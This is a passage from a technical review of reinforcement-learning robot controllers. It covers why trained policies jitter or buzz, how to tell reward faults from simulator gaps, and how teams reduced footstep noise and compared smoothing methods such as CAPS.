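| Roughness in simulation (thousandths) | 0.29 | 3.23 |
| Roughness in flight (thousandths) | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Current in flight (amps) | 8.07 | 22.87 |

In flight, the two controllers tracked about equally well, but the Neuroflight policy drew nearly three times the current. The fault was visible in the heat and power drain but not in the tracking score.

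Most of the roughness in Neuroflight's control signal was already measurable in simulation, although Mysore and colleagues write that the Neuroflight reward consistently gave smooth control there and that the oscillation appeared on the real drone. The signal was about eleven times as rough as the PID signal both in simulation and in flight. Its roughness rose by a third from simulation to flight, but the PID controller's rose by slightly more.

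The group then trained new controllers on the same simulated drone with a different reward. The new reward was the geometric mean of separate scores for tracking, smoothness and thrust, so good tracking could no longer make up for a jittery signal. The new controllers tracked better than the old one, with an error of 4.20 degrees per second, and drew 5.86 amps on average. The main oscillation fell from about 330 Hz to about 130 Hz and became much weaker.

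The physics model had not changed, so this supports the group's view that the reward was largely to blame. But they had also given the policy its previous command as an input, trained it on more realistic pilot inputs and stopped training early, so this isn't proof. Policies that trained for longer did better in simulation but often worse in the air, which suggests that errors in the simulator mattered too.

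A more recent drone project found a mismatch that looks more like a simulator gap. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a neural controller for PX4, an open-source autopilot. Position and velocity in flight largely matched the simulation, but the motor commands differed more. The team attributes this to wrong estimates of the motors' time constants (how quickly a motor reaches a new speed) and proposes measuring them on a test bench. If they are right, correcting the time constants in the simulator would fix the mismatch without a new reward term.

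### Vibrating fingers and dropped cubes

TriFinger is a research robot with three jointed, soft-tipped fingers around a small arena. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation to lift a 6.5 cm cube into a target position and orientation, then ran them on six physical robots. The main reward term depended on how far the cube's corners were from their targets. It gave 1 for a perfect match, about 0.92 for a 2 cm error and 0.18 for a 10 cm error.

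The team noticed that policies trained in simulation tended to output oscillating actions, which transferred badly and wore out the hardware. Penalizing changes in the action made the movements smoother and improved performance. Even so, vibration on the real robots could make the cube slip and fall.

The team suspects that the shaking came partly from bending in the robot's parts and from the complicated contact between the soft fingertips and the cube, neither of which the simulator modelled. Noise in the cube's estimated position also caused shaking. Cameras updated that estimate ten times a second, with a delay of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

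To reduce the vibration, Gürtler and colleagues trained a second policy with a moving average on its actions. It dropped the cube less often, especially late in the 30-second attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the cube was in place when time ran out. The smoothed policy succeeded in 64% of attempts, no better than the unsmoothed policy, which succeeded in 67% on the robot and 87% in simulation. The smoothed policy's average return was 13% higher because it kept the cube closer to the target over the attempt as a whole. Vibration therefore contributed to the drops, but reducing it did not raise the success rate.

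### A velocity term that rewarded diving

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 on real ground, entirely without simulated training, and it learned to walk in about 20 minutes. The reward was 1 per step while the forward speed was between the target and twice the target, and less outside that range. There was also a small deduction for turning.

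In early experiments the robot dived forward. The reward used speed along the robot's own body axis, which points towards the ground when the robot pitches over. If the robot moves horizontally at speed v, falls at speed w and is nose-down by an angle θ, the measured forward speed is

$$v_{\text{body}} = v\cos\theta + w\sin\theta$$

When the robot is tilted 30 degrees nose-down, half of its falling speed counts as forward speed, and at 90 degrees all of it does. The robot therefore earned the walking reward by falling quickly onto its head. Smith and colleagues projected the velocity onto the ground plane, so only horizontal motion counted.

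The robot learned the dive on the physical machine, so a simulator can't be the cause. The fault was entirely in the reward specification, and it was unusually easy to see. The designers rewarded forward speed but defined "forward" relative to the wrong thing.

### Two policies for the same dance

The dancing humanoid of Zhao and colleagues is the clearest published case of a fault that people noticed by hearing it. The team trained a policy for an eight-second dance on a Unitree G1, using a nine-term reward and about six hours on one graphics card. The standard method for this kind of imitation failed before it reached hardware, so they added more domain randomisation and L2C2, a term in the training loss that keeps the policy's output similar for neighbouring observations.

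To test what L2C2 contributed, the researchers also trained a policy without it, and only that policy made the actuators buzz. Both policies would have passed a test that recorded only whether the robot finished the dance.

The team ran each policy 15 times in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training, and computed four measures:

- the root-mean-square acceleration of the joints
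- their root-mean-square jerk
- violations of the joints' position limits
- the share of energy in the joint motion above 10 Hz

They repeated this with increasing sensor noise. L2C2 lowered all four measures, and its advantage grew as the noise increased. Simulation could therefore have shown which policy was rougher before either one ran on the robot.

The growing advantage also suggests that the buzz comes from noise in the real sensors, which a sensitive policy passes on to the motors. Such a policy can respond sharply to tiny changes in its observations and still look fairly smooth when the simulated sensors are clean. The reward was the same for both policies, so it was not enough to rule out the more sensitive one.

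The evidence from hardware is more limited. Zhao and colleagues had no motion-capture system and describe the physical results qualitatively. They report neither a sound level nor a measure of joint motion on the robot. Two policies are also too few to show how much simulated jerk produces audible noise.

The dance test is part of a larger routine for catching faults before deployment. The main part of that routine is a set of scripted tests that give every simulated robot the same sequence of commands, such as a steady sweep through walking speeds or a slow change in standing height. The software records tracking along with each joint's jerk, acceleration and limit violations, so an engineer can see which joint is at fault.

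Scripted tests are useful mainly because they are repeatable. For one walking policy, 50 seconds of random commands gave an average forward-speed error of 0.142 metres per second, with a spread of 0.019 between runs, and it took 500 seconds to reduce the spread to 0.003. A scripted sweep gave consistent results in 50 seconds, which makes it easier to spot a small rise in jerk after someone changes the reward. The team also found that policies that kept violating joint limits in the training simulator reliably failed when moved to the second simulator.

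### Shaking that depends on the joint controller

The best evidence that a robot can shake without having a bad reward comes from Bronars and colleagues, whose robot arm oscillated under stiff, heavily damped gains. They tried 49 combinations of stiffness and damping on the arm, a Franka Research 3. For each combination, they trained policies for reaching tasks in the fitted simulator and ran them on the arm 30 times.

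When the arm followed a fixed wave-like command, stiff, heavily damped settings made the difference between simulated and real motion more than ten times smaller than other settings did. Yet these settings transferred worst when a policy gave the commands. In one reaching task, the average error between simulated and real trajectories was 0.043, compared with 0.010 at the other settings. With the simulated physics randomised by 10%, the errors were 0.060 and 0.018. A simulator can therefore match the real robot closely on fixed commands and still have errors that affect a reactive policy.

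Shaking also became less common when the policy acted less often, falling from 21.8% of runs at 100 actions a second to 5.0% at 10. The drop was sharpest between 50 and 20. Bronars and colleagues think the slower rate lets the joints settle before the next command, so the policy reacts to fewer brief, unfamiliar readings.

The frequency result does not establish that explanation, though it is plausible. A policy that acts 10 times a second cannot alternate faster than 5 Hz, whatever the cause of its jitter. The team also trained new policies for each rate, and Mysore and colleagues found that networks acting much faster than the system can respond seem more prone to learn rough behaviour. The slower policies may therefore have been smoother before the team ran them on the arm. The procedure for choosing policies also allowed some violations of the torque-rate limit in simulation, because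 the real arm enforces that limit itself.

Directly comparing the policy's inputs in simulation and on the real arm gives stronger evidence for a simulator gap. At stiff, heavily damped settings, the real arm's readings were very unlikely to occur in simulation. At soft, heavily damped settings, the two sets of readings overlapped closely. The policy's outputs also differed most between simulation and reality where the arm's trajectories differed most.

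### How delay, noise and stiff gains sustain the shaking

A toy problem that Mysore and colleagues used to study jitter also helps to explain the loop. A system has some distance e to its target, and each action moves it by exactly the amount commanded. If the policy corrects a fraction k of the error it observes, then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_t$$

The best choice is k = 1, which removes the error in a single step. Now suppose that on the physical machine each reading arrives one step late:

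$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-1}$$

With k = 1 and an initial error of 1, the errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeat indefinitely. At 50 actions a second, this six-step cycle is a shake of about 8 Hz. The policy is perfect in the simulator but oscillates on the robot with the same reward. A more cautious policy with k = 0.5 also overshoots, but its oscillation shrinks by about 30% per step. If k is above 1, the oscillation grows.

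Stiffer gains act much like a larger k, because the PD controller turns the same correction into a larger torque. Noise triggers corrections even when the robot is at its target. Suppose a noisy reading is off by 0.01 radians and a sensitive policy responds by moving the joint target by 0.05 radians. This changes the torque by 1.25 newton-metres at a stiffness of 25, and by 5 newton-metres at a stiffness of 100. The joint moves, the sensors register real motion on top of the noise, and the policy corrects again.

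Bronars and colleagues derived how much random errors in the commands disturb a single mass under PD control. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the variance of the position error settles at

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta q] = \frac{\sigma^2 K_p}{2K_d}$$

In the formula, more stiffness makes the disturbance worse, as the loop would suggest, and more damping reduces it. But the real arm shook most when stiffness and damping were both high. The formula assumes that the errors do not depend on how the mass moves, so it leaves out the policy's reaction. In the full loop, heavy damping turns small velocity errors into large torques, and the policy then responds to the resulting motion.

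Damping can be too low as well as too high. Smith and colleagues settled on a value of 10 for their simulated quadruped after finding that 1 made it unstable and 20 kept it from reaching its target speed.

The toy problem also showed that jitter can arise without a specification gap or a simulator gap. Mysore and colleagues trained several standard learning algorithms on it, without noise or complicated dynamics. The policies tended towards all-or-nothing corrections and oscillated around the target, even though the simple rule k = 1 solves the problem perfectly. The researchers suspect that the policies learned to oscillate early in training and never unlearned it.

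### Telling the two gaps apart

When a robot shakes, the easiest first step is to check whether the policy's commands are smooth in simulation with the random exploration used in training switched off. If they are, the next step is to find out what differs on the robot.

| Observation | Most likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commands already jitter in simulation | The reward or the training | The Neuroflight policy measured by Mysore and colleagues |
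| In that simulation, a smoother policy earns less reward | Specification gap | Seyde and colleagues' simulated quadruped |
| In that simulation, a smoother policy earns more reward | Training missed the best policy | The toy problem of Mysore and colleagues |
| Simulated motion becomes much rougher when engineers add sensor noise | A policy too sensitive to its observations | The dance policy without L2C2, from Zhao and colleagues |
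| Readings on the robot lie outside the range seen in simulation | Simulator gap | The stiff, heavily damped arm of Bronars and colleagues |
| The fault develops during training on the real robot | Specification gap | The diving robot of Smith and colleagues |

The fourth row can involve both gaps. If the training simulator had less noise than the robot, there was a simulator gap. If the noise was realistic and a twitchy policy still scored well, the reward penalized twitching too weakly. The first row has an exception too, because the excessive simulated damping that NVIDIA warns about can be why jitter lowers the reward so little.

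Engineers can also rule out causes by adding them to the simulation one at a time. Gürtler and colleagues raised the simulated noise to twice the level they had measured on the real robots, and the lifting policy's success rate fell only slowly. Since the simulation already included the delays, they concluded that contact forces and bending probably explained most of the remaining difference from the real robots. However, they measured how often the policy lifted the cube, not how much the robot vibrated.

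A fix that works is poor evidence of what caused the fault. Filtering the commands, slowing the policy or training it to be smoother can reduce a robot's shaking whether its reward was incomplete or its simulator was wrong. When Mysore and colleagues added CAPS, a training-loss term that favours similar actions at successive moments and in similar states, all of their policies became fit to fly, but either cause could explain that improvement. A better test is to change only the reward or only the simulated physics, retrain the policy and check whether the fault remains.

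Zhao and colleagues advise correcting the simulator instead of compensating through the reward when a robot behaves very differently in simulation and on hardware. This is practitioners' advice, not a measured result, but it agrees with Menlo's experience that extra rewards did not stop its humanoid from oscillating. The advice does not apply to a policy like Neuroflight's, which was about as rough in simulation as in flight when compared with a conventional controller.

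### How common these faults are

These cases don't show how often trained robots shake, because the few available counts come from unusual samples. The 21.8% from the arm experiments covers a grid of gain settings that deliberately included extremes. For Neuroflight, one of the Boston papers reports a single controllable policy among dozens, while the other reports a handful that were fit to fly. Gürtler and colleagues trained their policy from 20 random starting points, tried all 20 versions on the real robots and kept the best, so their published results are for the best of the 20.

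Publication bias exaggerates some faults and hides others. A team with a new smoothing method has an incentive to describe how badly the older policy shook, and both Boston papers and the L2C2 comparison fit that pattern. A company that fixes a robot's buzzing knee before launch, or abandons a robot that never walked well, has little reason to write about it. Faults that people can hear or see are also more likely to be published than gears that wear out a few months early.

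Published reports of failures often lack the measurements needed to explain them. Mysore and colleagues point to earlier quadrotor work by Molchanov and colleagues, in which some policies flew stably, some oscillated visibly and some could not take off. Molchanov and colleagues did not investigate the causes or report how the control signals behaved, so readers cannot tell whether the jitter was already present in simulation. Zhao and colleagues name simulator gaps and over-aggressive policies as the main failures they met during development, but give no count of either.

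## Sound measurements: learning to walk quietly

Owners of aibo, Sony's pet robot dog, complain that it walks too loudly. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make it quieter. Because their simulator computed no sound, they penalised the speed at which the feet hit the floor, then recorded the real robot to check that it was quieter.

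Later studies of quiet walking follow the same steps. Someone objects to a noise, and engineers work out its likely cause and penalize a simulated quantity that stands in for the noise. They then use a microphone to check whether the penalty made the robot quieter. Because the complaint comes first, these studies show that engineers can reduce a known noise, but not that designers will foresee one nobody has heard yet.

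### How to read a decibel figure

The decibel (dB) is a logarithmic unit for comparing two sounds:

$$\Delta L = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_1}{P_2} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

P is sound power and p is sound pressure, which microphones measure. The factor is 20 for pressure because power grows with the square of pressure. The 13.5 dB reduction on the snowman robot *Olaf* is therefore a power ratio of 10^1.35, or about 22, and a pressure ratio of about 4.7.

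The snowman robot sounded about 40% as loud as before, not 22 times quieter, if a 10 dB reduction halves the perceived noise. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (Yu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses this common rule of thumb. Many studies report A-weighted levels (dBA), which give less weight to frequencies that people hear poorly.

The measured sound level also depends on the microphone's position. Cao, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Acoustic Noise*, note that the level falls by 6 dB each time the distance from the source doubles. Indoors, the room's shape and materials also affect the loudness at a listener's position, which the project *ANAVI* trained robots to judge from images. These differences make decibel figures from different studies hard to compare. Yu and colleagues recorded an average of 50 dB with a smartphone at a walking person's ear, and compared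 this with the 65 dB that another team reported for wheeled guide robots. A different phone or distance could account for much of that gap.

### Slowing the foot before it lands

A foot of mass m landing at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², some of which becomes sound on impact. Cao and colleagues assume that the sound's amplitude is proportional to the square root of the impact energy, and so to the foot's speed. If so, halving the landing speed lowers the sound level by 6 dB.

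In the aibo reward, the main noise term subtracted 25 times the squared speed of the foot at contact. Smaller terms penalised joint acceleration and sudden body tilt, which often followed loud steps. When training started with these weights, it failed or the robot learned to stand still, which is silent. Action penalties caused the same problem in the simulated tasks of Seyde and colleagues. Watanabe and colleagues avoided it by starting the foot-speed penalty at a fifth of its final weight and raising it once the robot followed its velocity commands well.

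The policy could also soften the joints. Besides twelve target angles, it produced twelve numbers that set each joint's stiffness between 3 and 7 and its damping between 0.03 and 0.05. The trained policy lowered both just before a foot landed, then raised the stiffness at the shoulder so that the leg could carry weight. To time this, it relied on on-off contact switches in the feet. Without the switch readings, the robot fell often once the penalties rose, and it learned not to walk at all.

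The team measured sound with a microphone on the back of aibo's head, about 10 cm from the feet. They compared the new policy with an ordinary learned policy and two of Sony's commercial controllers, one designed for quiet walking. The new policy was the quietest at every speed they compared.

In simulation, the average contact speed was 0.417 metres per second for the ordinary policy and 0.123 for the quiet one. If sound amplitude is proportional to contact speed, the quiet policy should be about 10.6 dB quieter. This estimate is rough because it uses average speeds and counts only noise from the feet. Joint acceleration and body tilting also fell, so comparing these two policies does not show which of the three penalties contributed most to the noise reduction.

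Cao and colleagues used a similar stand-in on a Unitree Go1, a larger four-legged robot. They trained a network to estimate how far each leg was through its swing, from 0 at lift-off to 1 at contact, using only recent joint and body readings. The penalty on downward foot speed grew exponentially with this estimate, so a given speed counted about 2.7 times as much at contact as at lift-off. A number β between 0 and 1, which the operator can change without retraining, set how much quietness mattered:

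$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{foot}} + (1 - 0.2\,\beta)\, r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{other}}$$

The foot term has no weight at β = 0 and full weight at β = 1, where the weight on the reward for following velocity commands falls to 80% of its usual value.

A sound sensor mounted on the robot about 30 cm above the ground recorded five runs on each of three floors at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second. The comparison included the Go1's factory controller and DreamWaQ, a learned policy for rough terrain.

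| Controller | Mean level over wood, carpet and tiles (dBA) | Peak level (dBA) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| DreamWaQ | 72.6 | 81.6 |
| New policy, β = 0 | 68.9 | 76.5 |
| New policy, β = 1 | 64.8 | 73.0 |

Cao and colleagues report an average noise reduction of about 8 dBA, which matches the gap between DreamWaQ and the new policy at its quietest setting. Nearly half of that gap remained at β = 0, with the foot term switched off. One network learned every setting, so gentle footfalls from the quiet settings may have carried over to the fast one. Other differences from DreamWaQ may also have helped. Raising β from 0 to 1 lowered the mean level by 4.1 dB, partly because the robot walked more slowly than commanded. In a separate test on wood, with the controllers compared at equal actual speeds, the quiet setting was still the quietest.

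Compared with DreamWaQ, the quiet setting lowered the mean sound level most on carpet, by 9.4 dB, followed by 7.7 dB on wood and 6.2 dB on tiles. The paper, however, describes the reductions as largest on noisy floors such as wood and tiles.

### Softening the stop

Landing speed is only part of what makes a footstep loud, because a foot that stops abruptly makes more noise than one that slows down gradually. The *Olaf* reward therefore penalised the change in each foot's vertical velocity from one simulation step to the next:

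$$r_{\text{impact}} = -\sum_{\text{feet}} \min\!\big(\Delta v_z^2,\; \Delta v_{\max}^2\big)$$

Suppose a foot descends at 0.4 metres per second. Stopping it in a single time step incurs a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16. Stopping it evenly over ten time steps incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.04² = 0.016, a tenth as much. The cap exists because the physics engine can produce very large velocity changes when it resolves a contact, and these would have destabilised training.

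This term produced the 13.5 dB reduction, but the team does not report the microphone's position or the absolute levels. The penalty also smoothed away small details of the animators' walk, such as a dip of the foot in mid-swing.

Force is another possible proxy for noise. *QuietPaw* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combined contact force with impact speed in a noise cost for the Unitree Go2. Training maximised the walking reward while keeping this cost under a limit, instead of treating the cost as a penalty. The operator can adjust the limit while the robot walks. A smartphone on the robot's back recorded lower sound levels as the limit tightened, and the robot was louder on wood than on rubber at the same speed.

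Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, penalised force alone on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They first recorded the real robot walking on force-sensing insoles, then trained a network to estimate the vertical force under each foot from 0.12 seconds of joint data. A training term required the estimates to agree with the robot's equations of motion. With this term, the typical error was about 14 newtons, and without it, 106 newtons for the left foot and 79 for the right. The insoles were no longer necessary once the network had learned the relationship. The walking reward then subtracted a multiple of the squared forces:

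$$r_{\text{impact}} = -\alpha\big(f_{\text{left}}^2 + f_{\text{right}}^2\big)$$

No policy can bring this penalty to zero, because the floor has to support the robot's weight W. The squared forces add up to W² when one foot carries all the weight and to W²/2 when both feet share it equally. The term therefore discourages force peaks, but it also favours keeping both feet on the ground for longer.

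Hu and colleagues put a microphone on each leg, about 15 cm above the ground, and had the robot walk at 1.2 metres per second on concrete, carpet, wood and a yoga mat. Without shoes, the mean level was 7.17 dB lower than with a standard learned policy, and the peak level was 4.98 dB lower. The microphones were not calibrated, so only the differences are meaningful. The mean also differed by 4.17 dB from that of Unitree's factory controller, which seems to have been quieter. But on the Go1 the factory controller was the loudest, so a reported improvement depends heavily on the baseline.

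The team also tested the policy in skate shoes, trainers and high heels. Walking in high heels on wood was nearly 20 dB louder than walking in trainers on the yoga mat. Shoes and floor together made a much bigger difference than the new reward did.

### Heat is easier to simulate than sound

The snowman robot also had a silent fault. Small actuators in its slim neck support a large head, and they often overheated in early experiments. Heat, unlike sound, changes slowly enough to simulate with one extra equation per actuator:

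$$\dot{T} = -c_1\,(T - T_0) + c_2\,\tau^2$$

The first part describes cooling towards a base temperature T₀, and the second describes heating at torque τ. The team fitted the constants to 20 minutes of recordings from the real robot. On a new ten-minute run, the predicted temperature was off by 1.87 °C on average.

The policy received the actuator temperatures as inputs and was penalized whenever an actuator heated too fast. The allowed rate was proportional to how far the actuator was below 80 °C, falling from about 1.6 degrees per second at 75 °C to zero at 80 °C. Limiting the rate encouraged the policy to act before an actuator got too hot, which a penalty applied only above 80 °C would not have done.

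In the test, the robot looked upward while slowly turning its head. Without the thermal term, the neck actuator reached 100 °C within 40 seconds and the team stopped the run. With the term, the robot ran for an hour, and the actuator averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. The policy kept the actuator cooler by letting the head sink towards level as it neared its temperature limit, and the average joint error at the end was 0.14 radians (8 degrees).

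### Quietness, speed and robustness

Watanabe and colleagues measured how much climbing ability aibo lost by walking quietly. They gave the robot 20 seconds to climb a slope half a metre long, and made the slope steeper until the robot failed. The ordinary policy was the loudest and climbed the steepest slope, at 7 degrees, while the quiet policy did worst of all the controllers tested.

Changing the training reduced the conflict between quietness and robustness. When the team raised the maximum height of the simulated bumps from 1 cm to 3 cm, the resulting policy was about as robust as the ordinary one and still the third quietest. Training on a wider range of floor friction also improved robustness but made walking slightly noisier. At least some of the quiet policy's weakness on slopes therefore came from training on floors that were too smooth.

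Quiet policies can also follow the commanded speed less accurately. In the Go2 simulations, policies trained separately for each noise limit almost always stayed within it, but on flat ground they missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.66 metres per second. The adjustable policy missed by only 0.30, but it exceeded its noise limits by more, an average of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.013 for the separate policies. The extra noise may partly explain its better tracking.

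Yu and colleagues made a Go1 walk quietly without a learned policy. Their controller repeatedly plans the forces on the feet from a physics model. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 0.32 metres per step, compared with 0.12 under the factory controller, so it takes about three steps a second instead of eight. If every footfall were equally loud, that change alone would lower the mean sound level by about 4 dB. With the new controller, the foot also moves downward for 65% of each swing, so it lands more slowly. The total reduction was nearly 10 dB.

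Slow steps make balancing harder. In simulation, an older planning controller could not walk stably with 0.3-second leg swings and a steady pull, like that of a person holding the robot's harness. The new controller, which uses a more accurate model of the body's rotation and replans up to 500 times a second, stayed stable. On a soapy board, it could turn about as fast without falling as a policy trained with a noise-reduction reward. Better balance control can recover some of the robustness lost by walking quietly.

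### What the stand-ins leave out

All of these stand-ins concern the feet, except the smaller aibo terms on joint acceleration and body tilting. The table compares what each one rewards and omits.

| Stand-in | Used by | Behaviour it encourages | Noise it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot speed at or near contact | Watanabe and colleagues; Cao and colleagues | Slow landings | Differences in how abruptly the foot stops |
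| Change in vertical foot velocity | *Olaf* | Gradual braking | Scraping as the foot slides sideways |
| Contact force and impact speed | Zhang and colleagues | Slow landings with low force | Differences between floors |
| Estimated vertical force | Hu and colleagues | Low force peaks and shared load | Scraping, and impacts too brief for the estimator |
| Joint acceleration | Watanabe and colleagues | Smoother joint motion | Steady motor whine |

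The force estimator can miss brief impacts because it works at 50 readings a second. A sharp contact can start and finish in the 20 milliseconds between two readings, yet people notice the hard click it makes.

None of the foot measures detects the actuator buzz that Zhao and colleagues described in a dancing humanoid. Yu and colleagues identified footfalls and knocking gears as the two main sources of noise on a walking quadruped. They also found that higher damping gains made the motor windings noisier. They lowered the gain from the usual 1 or 2 to 0.5 on flat ground, but raised it again on stairs, where the feet had to land accurately.

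Watanabe et al. and Cao et al. consider actuator noise minor compared with footsteps, but neither team measured it separately. Yu et al. noticed the winding noise while tuning but give no decibel figure. A simple test would be to hang the robot from a frame and replay the same leg movements in the air, which would remove the footfalls and leave the noise of the motors and gears, though under a lighter load.

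The closest thing to a separate measurement is the 55 dBA that Cao and colleagues recorded from a stationary Go1 with only its cooling fan running. Sound powers add, so the fan supplied about a tenth of the sound power at the quietest setting, which averaged 64.8 dBA. If footsteps made up all the rest, making them another 10 dB quieter would lower the total by only about 7 dB. The fan and motors make up a larger share of the noise as the feet get quieter, and no reward term on foot speed will reduce it.

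A foot penalty could make the motors louder if the policy slows each foot with abrupt corrections. The recordings partly account for this, because a microphone on the robot picks up the motors as well as the feet. Any extra motor noise in these studies was too small to cancel the noise reduction from softer footsteps.

The reward also leaves out the floor. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition via Annotation-Free Adaptation and Pretrained-Model Transfer* (2026) explains that each footfall makes the floor vibrate, so the sound depends on the floor's mass, stiffness, damping and internal structure. A landing speed that is acceptable on carpet can be too loud on a wooden floor. An adjustable limit lets the operator correct for this by ear, but the policies have no measurement of their own loudness.

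### How people react to robot noise

Researchers call the sounds that a machine makes as a by-product of moving "consequential sounds". Allen, Drummond and Kulić studied their effect in 858 trials with 182 participants in *Robots Have Been Seen and Not Heard* (2024). A Monash University project, *Augmenting Consequential Sounds Produced by Robots for Improved Human Robot Interaction*, summarises findings that link these sounds to more negative feelings such as anxiety, more distraction and less willingness to share a space with the robot.

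For blind people, the noise is also a safety problem. Yu and colleagues interviewed guide-dog handlers, who rely on faint sounds such as the noise of approaching cars and echoes from walls. Four handlers then walked with the Go1 under the factory controller and the new one, in varied order and without being told which was which. All four noticed that the new controller was quieter. One compared the factory controller to a small snowblower, and another said that such noise could be dangerous when a handler is listening for a signal to cross the street. The sample was small, and the handlers had practised with the new controller before the comparison, which may have favoured it.

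Noises other than footsteps also bother people. Zhang, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Consequential Robot Sound*, edited the sound in videos of industrial robot arms. Across four studies, people found the quieter arms less discomforting. They also seemed to prefer "cute" sounds, and an earlier pilot study suggested that higher-pitched robots might seem more competent, so decibel level does not capture everything that matters to listeners.

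*Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) compared three robots in virtual reality. The 24 participants found the HSR, a wheeled home-assistance robot, less annoying and more trustworthy than the four-legged Go1 or the small wheeled Turtlebot. The Turtlebot takes no steps, so its poor rating must have come from other sounds, which a penalty on footfalls would not have reduced.

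## Controlled comparisons of ways to suppress shaking

Making a robot's footfalls softer does little to quiet a buzzing motor, because the buzz often starts in the policy's commands. Engineers can discourage rough commands in the reward, filter them before they reach the motors, add a smoothness term to the training loss, build a less sensitive network, or limit the robot's motion during training. Several teams have compared these methods, mostly in simulation. In nearly every comparison, the team's own method did best, so some caution about the rankings is warranted.

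### Penalties in the reward

The most common remedy is to subtract a multiple of the squared change in action from the reward, often alongside penalties on joint acceleration and torque. A squared-torque penalty, like the squared-voltage penalty on Xu and Tran's cart, depends on the size of the torque and not on how often it reverses. An acceleration penalty rises when the joint shakes, but it doesn't capture rapid changes in the commands that the joint is too heavy to follow.

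*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* shows how much the weight on action change matters. The team trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded motions, then measured the share of the action's energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human motor control.

| Weight on action change | Walking | Table-tennis footwork | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 27.1% | 26.6% |
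| 0.01 | 9.2% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% | Failed to learn |

No single weight suited every motion. The highest weight gave the smoothest walking and footwork, but the humanoid never learned the backflip with it. At a weight of 0.1, the humanoid learned all three motions, though the backflip took longer and the walk kept more than half of its high-frequency share.

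Exploration noise helps explain why this penalty is hard to tune. During training, the team added noise with a variance of 0.01 to each joint's command. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 0.02, so the noise alone adds 0.02 per joint to the expected squared change at every step. The finished walking policy, trained with no penalty, had an average squared change of at most 0.0031 per joint. For a policy like that, the penalty would mostly measure noise that the policy cannot remove. Smoothness terms in the training loss avoid this problem because they use the policy's mean output, which doesn't include the noise.

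### Filters on the output

An output filter leaves the policy alone and smooths its commands before they reach the joint controllers. A simple kind, the exponential moving average, blends each new command with the filter's previous output:

$$\hat{a}_t = \alpha\, a_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{a}_{t-1}$$

A filter with a smaller α smooths more but responds later, and the delay can cause new oscillation. In the toy problem of Mysore and colleagues, the ideal policy removes the whole error in one step. With a filter at α = 0.5, the error instead goes through 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and 0, overshooting by a quarter of its initial size. The swings shrink by about 29% per step at α = 0.5 but by only 5% at α = 0.1, so the heavier filter makes the oscillation last longer.

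Mysore and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they added filters to a well-trained neural controller for this problem. They had tuned the filters for a conventional PID controller. The moving average and a median filter caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which outputs a weighted sum of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control. They suggest that the network had learned how the unfiltered system responds and overcorrected when the response changed.

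Training with the filter could prevent this, but the policy then needs its recent history as an input, because the same observation can lead to different results depending on the filter's internal state. Mysore and colleagues got this training to work on simple tasks but not on their drone. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) call filtering effective and common in robotics, but add that a policy's raw output may oscillate even more when a filter is used.

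### CAPS: smoothing through the training loss

In 2020 Mysore and colleagues introduced CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It adds two terms to the loss that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert + \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert, \qquad \bar{s}_t \sim \mathcal{N}(s_t, \sigma)$$

The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, compares the actions for two successive states. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, compares the action for a state with the action for a copy of that state disturbed by random noise of scale σ, which is set to match the expected sensor noise. The learning algorithm can calculate how to change the network to reduce both terms, whereas with a reward penalty it learns only by trial and error that smoother actions score better.

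On the toy problem, ordinary policies learned all-or-nothing corrections. Policies trained with CAPS learned corrections close to the ideal, a straight line where the correction equals the error.

The team's roughness score gives higher frequencies more weight:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

Here M_i is the strength of the signal at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling rate. A lower score means a smoother signal. Some later studies use the same score.

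For the drone tests, Mysore and colleagues replaced the complicated Neuroflight reward with one for tracking and minimum thrust. They trained ten policies with each version of the loss.

| Controller in flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Neuroflight policy | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
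| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with the best Neuroflight policy, CAPS used nearly 80% less power and improved smoothness by 96%, but its tracking error was 79% higher.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of CAPS because the reward changed along with the loss. In simulation, the team also trained policies on the same tracking reward with and without CAPS. The CAPS policies tracked about as well, with much smoother motor signals. Redesigning the reward also worked on this drone, where the group's resulting controllers tracked more accurately than the CAPS policies and drew only about one amp more.

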